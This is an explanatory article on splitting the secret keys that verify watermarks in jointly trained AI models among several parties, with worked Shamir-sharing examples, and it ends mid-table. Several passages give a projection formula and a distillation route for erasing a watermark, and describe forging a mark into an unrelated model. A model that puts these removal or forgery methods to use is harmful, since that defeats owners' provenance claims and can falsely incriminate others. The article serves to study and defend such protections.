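# Threshold secret sharing of the keys used to check AI models

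## What a model's verification key is and why a group would divide it

Threshold secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing a secret among several parties. Any group that reaches an agreed size, the threshold, can use the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing about it from its pieces. The secret may be the key to an encrypted archive or, in a recent use, the key used to check whether an AI model carries a hidden mark of its origin. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) presents the first threshold scheme of this kind for models that several organisations train together.

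Suppose five hospitals jointly train a model that reads chest X-rays. A year later, one of them finds a company selling a diagnostic tool that behaves very much like theirs. The company may have trained its own model, or someone at one of the hospitals may have passed on a copy. Comparing the two files will not settle this, because a thief can train the copy a little further (fine-tuning), which changes the numbers in the file but leaves the model about as good as before. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) rules out simple fingerprints of the file for this reason. The hospitals need to have put a mark in the model in advance that shows its origin and survives such changes.

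A neural network consists mainly of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A watermark is a hidden signal that the owners place in the model so that they can later show where it came from. To detect it they need a verification key, which in the system of Bakr and colleagues is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. The checker multiplies each weight of the suspect model by the matching number in the key and adds up the products. A marked model gives a higher total than an unmarked one because the owners shifted its weights slightly in the direction of the key during training. This is a white-box check, since the checker has to read the weights; in a black-box check, the checker only sends inputs to the model and looks at its answers. The total is then converted to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for unmarked models.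 Bakr and colleagues accept a model as theirs at a z-score of 4 or more, which an unmarked model would reach by chance about three times in 100,000.

For example, a model might have the four weights 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, and the key 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its key value and adding the results gives a total of 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0. If the owners add a tenth of the key to the weights, the weights become 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3, and the total rises to 0.4. In a real network the total for an unmarked model is never exactly zero, so the checker needs to know how much it varies. On one set of test images, Bakr and colleagues scaled the total to lie between −1 and 1 and found that it varied around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.009. A z-score of 4 then corresponds to a value of roughly 0.036, a faint signal that only someone with the key can detect.

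Black-box marks are instead checked through a model's answers. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label (one swirl of colour became "automobile") and trained an image classifier to answer with those labels. The pictures and their labels are the secret. A marked model gave the planted answer every time, while an unmarked one did so for 7% of the pictures when it had ten labels to choose from and 1% when it had a hundred, which is about what guessing would produce. Checking a model through its answers would help the hospitals a lot, because the company might run its tool behind a web page and never let anyone see the weights. The threshold system of Bakr and colleagues is white-box, so the hospitals must first get hold of the suspect model itself, perhaps through a court.

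### Why the key must stay secret

Readers who know digital signatures will find the name "verification key" misleading. A signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a verification key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The hospitals' verification key must stay secret, because whoever can read the mark can also erase it. Usage in the field varies. Adi and colleagues call their secret pictures the marking key and reserve "verification key" for a set of commitments, which are published values that fix the pictures without showing them, so that the owner cannot swap them later. In *ZKROWNN* (2023), the owner also keeps a private trigger key and produces a proof that any third party can check with a verification key. Bakr and colleagues use "watermark key" for their secret list of numbers, which is what the hospitals would divide.

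The four-weight model also shows how erasure works. Someone who knows the key computes the total, 0.4, divides it by the sum of the squared key numbers, 4, and subtracts the result times the key from the weights. The original weights come back and the total is zero again. Written for any size of model, with θ for the weights, τ for the key and ⟨ , ⟩ for "multiply the matching entries and add", the thief replaces

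θ by θ − (⟨θ, τ⟩ / ⟨τ, τ⟩) τ,

and the z-score drops to about zero. This takes no training data and hardly any computing time. The model should not suffer much either, since the subtraction is about as small as the nudge that put the mark there, and Bakr and colleagues found that at their recommended strength the nudge typically cost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

A key holder can also write the mark into a model that did not come from the hospitals, which would falsely incriminate its owner. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists both forgery and removal as dangers of disclosing a secret trigger.

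Using the key is risky. Adi and colleagues objected that in earlier schemes, which wrote the mark into the weights, the owner could use the key only once, because anyone who had seen it could remove the mark. They acknowledge that their own basic scheme has the same weakness, since an adversary who learns the trigger pictures during a check can retrain the model on them to remove the mark. They call such a scheme privately verifiable, meaning that it convinces a third party who is honest and keeps the key secret. A judge may be such a party, but each demonstration gives one more person the ability to remove the mark. In a group of five hospitals, five organisations already have some claim to see the key before any demonstration takes place.

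### Who should hold it

Privacy law, if nothing else, prevents the hospitals from pooling their X-rays, so they use federated learning. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. A central server sends every participant, or client, the same starting model. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the changes. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the improved model for the next round. The X-rays never leave the hospitals, but the changes can still reveal a good deal about them. The paper describes attacks in which a server reconstructs training data from the changes it receives.

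Secure aggregation closes that gap by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In the best-known design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two hospitals hold the values 4 and 7 and agree on 20, the server receives 24 and −13. It learns that the sum is 11 but cannot tell what either hospital contributed. Five hospitals form ten pairs, so each hospital adds or subtracts four random numbers, and all of them cancel in the sum.

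Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contributions but not the model. Every hospital receives the full averaged model in every round, so any of the five could leak it. *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning* starts from this risk. A mark in the model is therefore worth having. An owner who trains alone can lock the key away, but the hospitals have to decide who keeps it.

The hospitals might appoint one holder. Many schemes for joint training do this, usually with the server as the holder. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes one such system, Sigil, in which the clients keep the first and last layers of the network and the server runs the middle. The server alone generates a secret matrix and a secret string of bits, and it works the mark into the model through the training signals it sends to the clients. This suits a server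 that wants to protect its own stake, but it suits the hospitals badly because the others would depend on the holder for everything. The holder can lose the key, decline to run a test when the suspect is a business partner, or report a false result. It can also strip the mark and sell the model, and nobody else could show that the mark had ever been there.

Giving everyone a copy removes this dependence. He and Joshi (2025) did this in *PPFL-RDSN*, a system for reconstructing compressed images. All clients share one secret key, which selects between 0.01% and 1% of the weights and a direction for each. Every client pushes the same weights in the same directions, so the pushes reinforce one another in the average, and every client can check the mark before accepting a new version of the model. This is a sensible design for He and Joshi's main purpose, which is to catch a server that swaps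 or alters the model, but their secrecy argument covers only adversaries without the key, to whom the chosen weights look random. A client can use its key to recompute the weights and directions and undo the pushes, much as in the four-weight example. He and Joshi assume that clients follow the protocol. They test the mark against further training, deletion of 70% of the weights and added random noise, but not against a client who uses the key to remove it. If the five hospitals share a key, the protection of the mark depends on the least careful of them.

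The remaining simple option is for each party to embed its own mark. In *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021), each client uses a private matrix to read its own string of bits from the model without anyone's help. If one of five hospitals strips its own mark, the other four marks stay in place. But all the marks share the same weights, so they can conflict. In the paper's example, two clients use the same matrix, one with the string 010 and the other with 101, and the same sum of weights would have to be negative for one client and positive for the other. *FedIPR* proves that K clients with N bits each can all fit their marks into M adjustable channels if K × N is at most M and the matrices meet a technical condition. With 896 channels, the paper's figure for one small image network, five hospitals could have up to 179 bits each. Beyond the limit, some bits must be wrong. For ten clients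 with 100 bits each in 600 channels, the theorem guarantees only that some setting of the weights gets 80% of the bits right.

Crowding therefore varies in severity, and later designs have tried to reduce it. *FLClear* (2025), for example, uses keys that differ strongly between clients to prevent collisions. A related problem arises when each party nudges the weights in its own random direction, because averaging dilutes every nudge, especially in a large group. Five hospitals could probably tolerate both effects, but a consortium of a hundred probably could not. Even the five might dislike that each of them could test a suspect model and claim it without consulting the others.

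### Any three of five

Threshold sharing keeps one common mark, so no marks collide, and divides its key among the parties. In a t-of-K scheme, any t of the K parties can use the key. The five hospitals might choose t = 3, so that any three can test a suspect model. Each holds a share of the key, a list of numbers that looks random on its own. Two hospitals that combine their shares know no more about the key than an outsider does. If two hospitals close, lose their records or refuse to cooperate, the other three can still run the test. Setting t = 1 would amount to giving every hospital a copy of the key, and setting t = 5 would let any single hospital block a test.

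Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented such schemes in 1979, Shamir using points on a random curve and Blakley using intersecting planes. They wanted to protect a secret against both loss and theft, which neither a single copy nor many copies can do. Researchers applied secret sharing to watermarks well before anyone watermarked a neural network. Guo and Georganas (2003), in *Joint ownership verification for an image using digital watermarking*, gave the co-owners of a digital image distinct shares, from which an authorised group could jointly create the watermark.

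The closest forerunner is the scheme in Gui, Jiang and He's *Watermarking for joint ownership verification of digital images* (2006). A trusted third party held the watermarking key and divided it among the co-owners with Shamir's method. Each owner also received a separate detection mark, so owners could check the image alone or together, and the checks by single owners did not weaken as the number of owners grew. In a companion paper, *A new watermarking system for joint ownership verification* (2006), the watermark withstood simulated attacks by the co-owners themselves. The idea of giving co-owners shares of a watermarking key because they might act against one another is therefore about twenty years old.

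A jointly trained model is harder to mark than an image, though. An image is a finished file that a third party can mark in one step, while the hospitals' model is built over many rounds, on a server they do not fully trust, from updates that nobody may see individually. Bakr and colleagues had to mark the model without any hospital or the server holding the whole key during training, and then let three hospitals check for the mark without reassembling the key.

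### Three separate promises

People who propose a divided key tend to promise that the key is safe, that only the group can verify, and that no single member can remove the mark. Each promise has a different justification, and one can fail while another holds.

Fewer than t shares give no information about the key, however much computing power the holders have, provided that the dealer who creates the shares uses the right kind of arithmetic. This mathematical guarantee covers only the shares. The hospitals also see the model after every round of training, and each version carries more of the mark. Bakr and colleagues tested attackers who used these intermediate models to estimate the key, and they acknowledge that they have no proof of how hard the estimate must be.

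Control over who can verify also depends on how the parties run the test. If three hospitals met, rebuilt the key and checked the company's model, each would then have a full copy of the key. Any of them could later test models alone, or clean them, without meeting the threshold.

Resistance to removal depends on how the mark is embedded in the weights and on how much a thief is willing to spend, not on secret sharing, and the evidence for it is experimental. One method of removal, distillation, does not require the key. The thief trains a new network to imitate the marked network's answers, and the new network has its own weights, which were never adjusted to carry the mark. Bakr and colleagues found that this reliably removed their mark when the attacker had enough training data. A hospital that wanted to try it would already have the model and some of the data, and would not need anyone's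 share of the key.

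## Dividing the key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For any five scientists, there must be at least one lock they cannot open. The smallest solution needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Five hospitals with a threshold of three would need ten locks, one for each pair of hospitals, and each hospital would carry six keys.

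The same approach works on data. Someone could split the verification key into ten random lists that add up to it and give each hospital six of them, so that any two hospitals together lack exactly one list. But each hospital would have to store six times the length of the key, and that multiple soon becomes impractical for larger groups. Shamir's method gives each party one share, no longer than the secret, whatever the size of the group.

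### Points on a random curve

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. Shamir's scheme uses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and gives each party one other point on the curve. For a threshold of three, the curve is a parabola. Any three parties can redraw it and find the secret where it crosses the axis. Two parties can't learn the secret, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height.

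With ordinary numbers, some of those parabolas are more plausible than others, so the two parties could make a good guess. Shamir therefore works modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 97, the only numbers are 0 to 96, so 101 becomes 4 and −3 becomes 94. In this system, called a finite field, it is possible to divide by every number except zero. For example, dividing by 2 modulo 97 means multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves 1. Every number except zero has such a partner when the modulus is prime, whereas modulo 96 no number multiplied by 2 leaves 1.

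Suppose the hospitals' model had only two weights and the verification key were (5, −3). The hospitals would divide it as follows.

1. They agree on a prime that is larger than the number of parties and large enough to represent every possible key entry. Here they choose 97, which need not be secret.
2. A dealer, meaning a trusted party who creates the key, draws two random whole numbers between 0 and 96 for each key entry. For the entry 5 the dealer draws 17 and 5, which gives the polynomial 5 + 17x + 5x². For the entry −3 the dealer draws 3 and 20, which gives −3 + 3x + 20x².
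3. Hospital number i privately receives the values of both polynomials at x = i, modulo 97. For hospital 3 the first value is 5 + 51 + 45 = 101, which becomes 4.
4. The dealer deletes the key and the polynomials.

| Hospital | Share of the entry 5 | Share of the entry −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 |
| 2 | 59 | 83 |
| 3 | 4 | 89 |
| 4 | 56 | 38 |
| 5 | 21 | 27 |

Nobody receives the value at x = 0, since that is the secret. For a general threshold t, the dealer draws t − 1 random coefficients for each entry of the key, which gives a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. Shamir advises cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately. A watermark key already consists of separate numbers, one per weight, so the dealer repeats the procedure for each number.

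### Why two shares give nothing away

Hospitals 1 and 2 might pool their shares of the first entry, 27 and 59, and try to work out the secret. Let them guess a value s. If the polynomial is s + ax + bx², their shares require

s + a + b = 27 and s + 2a + 4b = 59 (modulo 97).

These two equations have exactly one solution for a and b:

a = (49 − 3s)/2 and b = (5 + s)/2.

The guess s = 5 gives the true coefficients, 17 and 5. The guess s = 7 gives 14 and 6, and s = 6 gives 64 and 54, because half of 11 is 54 modulo 97. All 97 guesses work equally well, and each fits exactly one polynomial.

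The dealer drew each coefficient uniformly, so all 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of coefficients were equally likely. For each possible secret, exactly one pair produces the shares 27 and 59, so the probability of seeing those shares was 1 in 9,409 whatever the secret was. The two hospitals therefore learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. If the dealer had favoured some coefficients, the shares could have made some secrets more likely than others.

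The same argument works for any threshold t. A group of t − 1 parties holds t − 1 points, and a guess at the secret adds one more, at x = 0. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 passes through t points with different x-values. The explicit formula below constructs one. If there were two, their difference would have t zeros, but a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 can have that many only if it is zero everywhere. Each guess therefore matches exactly one of the equally likely choices of coefficients. A smaller group has even less information. The argument holds however much computing power the parties have.

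Shamir states the result as every possible secret remaining equally likely. For a watermark key, it is more accurate to compare what a party believes before and after seeing the shares. Bakr and colleagues draw each key entry from a normal distribution (a bell curve), so anyone who has read their paper knows that an entry near zero is more probable than one near four. Seeing the shares does not change those odds. The key entries need not be uniform, but the other coefficients must be.

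### What goes wrong when the coefficients are not uniform

How much two shares reveal depends on how the dealer draws the coefficients. If a dealer skips the modulus and uses ordinary whole numbers, still drawing coefficients between 0 and 96, hospitals 1 and 2 may again hold 27 and 59. Now (5 + s)/2 must be a whole number, so the secret must be odd. Neither coefficient can be negative, so the secret must also lie between −5 and 16, which leaves eleven candidates.

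A dealer who keeps the modulus but draws only small coefficients makes a similar mistake. If the hospitals know that both coefficients lie between 0 and 20, the shares 27 and 59 are compatible with only seven secrets, the odd numbers from 3 to 15. Requiring a nonzero leading coefficient, so that the curve is a real parabola, also leaks a little information. The candidate s = 92 requires b = 0, so two hospitals could rule it out. Losing one candidate in 97 is a small loss, and with a large prime it would be negligible, but the proof no longer holds exactly.

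The dealer also needs new coefficients for every key entry. If the dealer reused 17 and 5 for the second entry, hospital 1 would hold the shares 27 and 19. Their difference, 8, is the difference between the two key entries, so the hospital would learn that difference on its own. If the dealer reused the coefficients for every weight, the hospital could work out the whole key up to one unknown constant.

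For a model with 11 million weights, roughly the size of the image classifier that Bakr and colleagues used, a threshold of three therefore takes 22 million random numbers. Computers usually produce that many by expanding a short random seed with a cryptographic generator. The secrecy is then as strong as the generator, which is still very strong, but it no longer holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

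### Rebuilding the key, and additive shares

Three hospitals could find the secret by solving three equations, but Lagrange's interpolation formula, known since the eighteenth century, is quicker. For hospitals 1, 2 and 3, the polynomial (x − 2)(x − 3)/2 equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 and x = 3. Two similar polynomials equal 1 at x = 2 and x = 3 respectively, and 0 at the other two points. Multiplying each polynomial by the matching hospital's share and adding the results gives a polynomial that passes through all three shares, so it must be the dealer's. At x = 0 the three individual polynomials equal 3, −3 and 1, which are the Lagrange coefficients for this coalition.

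The first key entry is then 3 × 27 − 3 × 59 + 4 = −92, which is 5 modulo 97. The second is 3 × 20 − 3 × 83 + 89 = −100, which is −3 modulo 97. For any coalition, the coefficient of member i is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other members j, computed modulo the prime. It depends only on who takes part, so anyone can compute it without seeing a share.

Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 have less convenient coefficients, 5/3, −5/3 and 1. Modulo 97, 1/3 is 65, because 3 × 65 = 195 leaves a remainder of 1, so 5/3 becomes 34. The first key entry is then 34 × 27 − 34 × 56 + 21 = −965, which again reduces to 5. Rounding 5/3 to 2 would give −37, which reduces to 60, the wrong value. *Secure PAC Bayesian Regression via Real Shamir Secret Sharing* (Gundersen, Kuskonmaz and Wisniewski, 2021) gives a compact example of the difference, in which 5/2 is 8 in the field modulo 11 but 2 in whole-number division.

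When hospitals 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their first share by their own Lagrange coefficient, they get 81, −177 and 4. Modulo 97 these are 81, 17 and 4, which add up to 102, or 5. Numbers that add up to the secret in this way are called additive shares. A group can work with them using only addition, but every member has to contribute. Shamir shares still work when some members are absent, and once a coalition has formed, the Lagrange coefficients convert its Shamir shares into additive ones.

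A hospital's additive share depends on which other hospitals take part. Hospital 1 always holds 27, but its additive share is 81 alongside hospitals 2 and 3, and 45 alongside hospitals 4 and 5. The hospitals must therefore agree on who is taking part before any of them multiplies its share by a coefficient. If all five take part, the coefficients are 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1, and the additive shares of the first key entry are 38, 89, 40, 11 and 21. Bakr and colleagues use additive shares for the full group during training, when every party adds its piece of the watermark to the model.

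Any three additive shares made in this way are still enough to rebuild the key, because dividing each one by its public coefficient recovers the Shamir share (38 divided by 5 is 27 modulo 97). If a dealer instead drew five fresh additive shares, choosing four at random and setting the last so that all five sum to the key, rebuilding it would take all five, and any four parties together would know nothing about the key.

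### Writing a real-valued key as whole numbers

A watermark key consists of numbers such as 0.7312 and −1.25, but the field in the example contains only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The usual remedy is fixed-point coding. The parties agree on a scale, such as 65,536, multiply each entry by it and round, so 0.7312 becomes 47,920 and −1.25 becomes −81,920. Negative numbers wrap around to the top of the field, as −3 became 94 in the example. To decode, the parties read values in the upper half of the field as negative and divide by the scale. With a scale of ten, the example key (5, −3) could stand for (0.5, −0.3).

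Rounding has almost no effect on the test. With a scale of 65,536, the typical rounding error in an entry is about 200,000 times smaller than the entry, and the errors largely cancel when the test adds up millions of entries.

The prime must be large enough for both the key and whatever the parties compute from it. Modulo 97, a total of 50 would look like −47, and the hospitals would mistake a marked model for an unmarked one. Suppose the suspect model has 11 million weights, none larger than 1 in absolute value, and the parties code both weights and key with the scale 65,536. Key entries drawn from a standard normal distribution almost never exceed 6 in absolute value. Taking 6 as the limit, the largest possible total is about 2.8 × 10¹⁷. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, is large enough to represent both positive and negative totals of that size, and numbers modulo this prime fit into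 the 64-bit words that ordinary processors handle.

Some researchers dislike this coding because totals can outgrow the field and wrap around. Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain*, simulated a fixed-point system called CodedPrivateML on the task of telling handwritten threes from sevens. With more than 100 training images, this overflow reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. Division is another weak point. Gundersen and colleagues mention methods for dividing two secret numbers in a field that take 17 rounds of messages at 32 bits of precision.

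Neither problem affects the hospitals much. Training a classifier on shared data multiplies the data by themselves and then by the changing weights, and the totals grow with the number of images. The core of the watermark test multiplies each secret number only once, by a number that everyone in the coalition can see. The parties know in advance how large the total can become, so they can choose a large enough prime, and they can find the total without dividing one secret by another.

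### Sharing over the real numbers

Running Shamir's recipe on ordinary decimal numbers would avoid the coding, and any t parties could still recover the secret. But the proof of secrecy fails, because it needs coefficients that take every value with equal probability. Such a draw is easy modulo 97 but, as Gundersen and colleagues point out, impossible on the infinite line of real numbers. The dealer therefore has to use some other distribution, such as a bell curve, and a large share then makes a large secret more likely.

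How much a share reveals about the key depends on the spread of the random coefficients. With a threshold of two, each key entry τ is hidden in a straight line τ + rx, and the party at point 1 holds τ + r. If the slope r is drawn from the same bell curve as the key, this share is half signal and half noise, and over the whole list of weights it has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the key. The correlation falls to about 0.45, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20 at points 2 to 5, because the multiplier x enlarges the noise.

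A correlation of 0.71 would reveal little about any one weight, but the watermark test adds up evidence from millions of them. If a marked model scores z = 10 with the full key, the party at point 1 would expect a score of about 7 using only its own share, and the party at point 2 would expect about 4.5. Both expected scores are above the pass mark of 4, so a threshold of two would allow two of the five parties to check models alone.

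Party 1 could also erase the mark. It knows the correlation between its share and the key because the method for splitting the key is public. It can measure the model's component along its share and subtract twice that component, which lowers the full key's score to about zero. This change is about 1.4 times as large as the one that added the mark, and a thief would probably accept a change of that size.

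With real-valued shares, raising the threshold to three does not stop two cooperating parties from estimating the key. If the coefficients are as spread out as the key, hospitals 1 and 2 can subtract twice the second share from seven times the first. This mostly cancels the unknown coefficients, and the result correlates about 0.85 with the key. They would learn nothing about the key from two shares computed modulo 97.

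Makkonen and Hollanti (2022), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers*, work out the leak for a scheme in which any two of three parties can recover the secret. If the secret has variance σ² and the random slope has variance ρ², the party at point α learns at most

½ log(1 + σ²/(α²ρ²))

about it, and exactly that much if both follow a bell curve. With equal variances and α = 1 this is half a bit per key entry, or about 5.5 million bits over 11 million weights. The formula also shows the way out, which is to make ρ much larger than σ. With coefficients a thousand times as spread out as the key, the leak falls to less than a millionth of a bit per entry and about 8 bits for the whole key. The correlation at point 1 drops to 0.001, far too little to run the test.

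So large noise can repair real-number sharing for practical purposes, but it reduces accuracy. Soleymani and colleagues prove bounds on both privacy and accuracy. They consider a secret of absolute size at most r, hidden with noise of spread σ, and show that c colluding parties learn at most log₂(1 + c²r²/σ²) bits about it. This bound shrinks as the noise grows but never reaches zero. They also bound distinguishing security, which is the most that changing the secret can change the probability of anything the colluders might observe. For large σ, this bound falls in proportion to r/σ.

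Computers store decimal numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so when a small secret sits inside a large random share, fewer digits are left for the secret. Soleymani and colleagues show that the bound on the error grows in proportion to the noise when the parties compute a linear function, the kind the watermark test needs. Roughly, each tenfold increase in the noise adds one digit of privacy and removes one digit of accuracy.

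Their figures, for secrets up to 255 and standard 64-bit decimals, show that more noise lowers the bound on the distinguishing measure but raises the bound on the error. With noise of spread 100,000, the bound on the distinguishing measure is about 0.004 and the bound on the error is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. With noise 100,000 times larger, the bounds are about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. At the largest noise level they list, the distinguishing measure is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, but the possible error exceeds 1.5.

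In an experiment with four servers and no collusion, a model trained on such shares was nearly as accurate as one trained in the usual way. Four servers with one curious member is an easy test, though, and the error bound assumes that every server returns its result. That assumption fails when only three of five hospitals take part.

Shares at points close to zero leak more, so Gundersen and colleagues describe a variant in which the dealer first picks random values for t − 1 randomly chosen parties and then derives the other shares from them. Soleymani and colleagues, and later Makkonen and Hollanti, use complex numbers and space the points evenly around a circle, so that all are equally far from zero and no party's share leaks more than another's. The circle also keeps rounding errors from growing, which is important in larger groups. With 128 parties at the points 1 to 128, the Lagrange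 coefficients for the full group reach about 2 × 10³⁷, but a 64-bit floating-point number carries only about 16 significant digits, so adding up the shares would return noise. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so the size of the coefficients makes no difference there.

The more recent *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2025) makes it easier to choose the noise. It gives a theorem for setting the variance so that a given number of colluders learn no more than a chosen amount δ, without a search through all possible coalitions. Here δ is an average per number shared, which is a reasonable unit for an image or a table of measurements. But a watermark key is a single secret spread over millions of numbers, so its owners would have to multiply δ by the number of weights to judge whether the total leakage is acceptable.

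Real-number sharing offers the hospitals little to justify these complications. It is fast and avoids overflow, which matters in long computations with many multiplications, but the watermark test is a single weighted sum. Fixed-point coding in a large field gives the shares exact secrecy, and its rounding error is too small to notice.

### A dealer, or no dealer

In the schemes described so far, a dealer creates the key. The basic version of Bakr and colleagues' system also works this way, except that the dealer also publishes a commitment to the key before deleting it. The dealer has little work to do. For a model with d weights, it sends each of the K parties a list of d numbers. If five hospitals shared the key for a model with 11 million weights, each would receive 88 megabytes at eight bytes per number.

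However, the hospitals have to trust that the dealer deleted the key, since nobody can prove that no copies of a file remain. A dealer who kept a copy would be the kind of single key holder the hospitals wanted to avoid, even if that dealer were a notary or a regulator with no interest in the model.

Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer. Each party acts as the dealer for a small secret of its own, and nobody ever computes the key, which is the sum of those secrets. The protocol in the appendix of Bakr and colleagues' paper has four steps.

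1. Each party k draws a random contribution w_k for every weight.
2. It hides the contribution in a random polynomial P_k of degree t − 1, with P_k(0) = w_k.
3. It sends the value P_k(i) privately to each party i.
4. Each party adds up the values it has received, including the one from itself. The total is its Shamir share of the key.

This works because adding polynomials adds their values at every point, including zero. The hospitals could have produced the shares of the first key entry as follows, again modulo 97.

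| Hospital | Its own polynomial | Value for hospital 1 | Value for hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 + 9x + 50x² | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 12 + 60x + 7x² | 79 | 63 |
| 3 | 71 + 33x + 94x² | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | 88 + 81x + 22x² | 94 | 47 |
| 5 | 85 + 28x + 26x² | 42 | 51 |
| Sum | 5 + 17x + 5x² | 27 | 59 |

The sums are the polynomial and shares from the earlier example, but no hospital has seen the polynomial in the last row. If hospitals 1 and 2 collude, they know their own contributions, 40 and 12, and two points on each of the other three curves. By the proof above, they learn nothing from those points about the contributions of hospitals 3, 4 and 5. If at least one of those contributions was uniformly random, the sum is uniformly random to them. A hospital can still send values that do not fit a single polynomial, and detecting this requires an additional proof from each sender.

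Without a dealer, every party sends a full list of d numbers to every other party, so total traffic grows with K²d, whereas a dealer would send Kd. Five hospitals sharing a key for 11 million weights would send 20 lists, or about 1.8 gigabytes in total and 350 megabytes per hospital. With 128 parties, the total would be about 1.4 terabytes. Total computation grows faster, in proportion to K²td, because each party evaluates a polynomial with t coefficients for every weight and every recipient.

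Bakr and colleagues timed the procedure for 4 to 16 parties on a simulated network of 1,000 megabits per second. It took each party from a few seconds to about half a minute. They raised the threshold along with the number of parties, and in the larger groups computing took longer than sending data. Since the group does this once, before training starts, the delay is minor for a model of that size. But for a language model with 70 billion weights, each of the five hospitals would send more than two terabytes, which would take about five hours on the same network.

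### What each party knows about its own contribution

The dealer-free procedure has a weakness that comes from the key's bell-curve distribution. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Bakr and colleagues describe the Shamir shares as fixed-point numbers in a finite field, but in the dealer-free procedure each party draws its contributions from a bell curve with variance 1/K, so that the sum of K contributions has variance 1. The procedure has no step for converting these decimals into field elements, and it doesn't specify how the parties draw the other coefficients of their polynomials.

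The two descriptions are compatible if each party rounds its contribution, encodes it as a whole number modulo a large prime, and draws the remaining coefficients uniformly from the field. The shares then have the secrecy that Shamir proved. Drawing those coefficients from a bell curve as well would make the shares leak information, as they do in real-number sharing.

Even in the careful version, each party keeps its own contribution to the key, which the proof does not cover. Each contribution is one of the K equal parts of the key, so its correlation with the key is 1/√K, or about 0.45 for five hospitals. If a marked model scores 10 with the full key, a single hospital testing it with its own contribution can expect a score of about 4.5, which is above the pass mark. Two hospitals that add their contributions reach a correlation of 0.63 and an expected score of about 6.3, although the threshold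 is three hospitals.

Bakr and colleagues write that the procedure preserves the secrecy of Shamir's scheme. This is true of the shares, but the parties also keep their contributions, which they need for training.

Each member contributes less in a larger group. With 128 parties, the correlation is 0.09, and a single party would see a score of about 0.9, which is indistinguishable from chance. Increasing the group size protects less against coalitions, because m colluding parties out of K reach a correlation of √(m/K). If the threshold is a bare majority, the largest coalition below it reaches about 0.7 regardless of group size.

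This problem did not arise in the modulo-97 example because the contributions were uniform over the whole field and their sum wrapped around, so knowing four of them revealed nothing about the sum. But a uniform sum can take any value in the field, and the parties need a key with entries small enough to scale and add to the weights without overflow. The difficulty is to agree on small random numbers without anyone holding a part of them.

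One way to do this is to use a key that consists only of 1s and −1s, as in the four-weight example. Each hospital shares a random sign for every weight, and the hospitals multiply the signs without revealing them. If even one of the five signs is unknown, the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so any four hospitals' signs reveal nothing about it. The multiplication is possible when fewer than half the group collude, as with two out of five. In the standard method, which Gundersen and colleagues describe, each party multiplies its own shares, and the group then exchanges messages to reduce the resulting polynomial to its original degree. Five signs take four such multiplications for every weight, so the setup would need several times as much traffic as the simple sum.

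A dealer avoids the problem without extra work, because it can draw small key entries and still give each party shares that look uniformly random. The hospitals would have to choose between letting one outsider briefly see the whole key and using a procedure that leaves every member with a faint copy of it. With only five members, the faint copy is strong enough to use, so a dealer whom all five trust is the safer choice unless they are willing to carry out the multiplications.

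## Putting the divided key into a jointly trained model

In Bakr and colleagues' method, the hospitals put the mark into the model during training, using the additive shares for the full group. Each hospital multiplies its share by a small number and adds the result to the model it has just trained. Each addition looks like noise on its own, but the five together push the model towards the key.

### One round of training

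A round with K parties has six steps.

1. The server sends every party the current model. Party k trains it on its own data, which gives a slightly different model, θ_k.
2. Each party measures the size of its update as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. It also keeps a running average of this size, in which the newest round counts for a tenth.
3. Each party calculates a strength, which is a constant c times the size of its update times its running average. With c = 0.025, an update of size 0.4 and a running average of 0.5 give a strength of 0.005.
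4. The parties add up their strengths by secure aggregation, so that everyone sees the total S and nobody sees another party's strength.
5. Each party submits θ_k + S·w_k through secure aggregation, where w_k is its additive share of the key τ.
6. The server divides the sum by K and sends out the result as the new model.

Since the additive shares add up to τ, the new model is

(θ_1 + … + θ_K)/K + (S/K) τ.

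The round therefore moves the model by S/K times the key, in addition to the ordinary training update. S/K is the average of the parties' strengths, so this shift does not shrink as more parties join.

The first key entry of the running example, 5, stands for 0.5 when the hospitals code the key in tenths. The example uses a total strength of 0.2, coded as 2. This is far stronger than a real mark but makes the numbers easier to see. Multiplying two numbers in tenths gives a result in hundredths, so the hospitals code their weights in hundredths.

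| Hospital | Trained weight | In hundredths | Additive share | Share times 2 | Submitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4 | 38 | 76 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 6 | 89 | 81 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3 | 11 | 22 | 25 |
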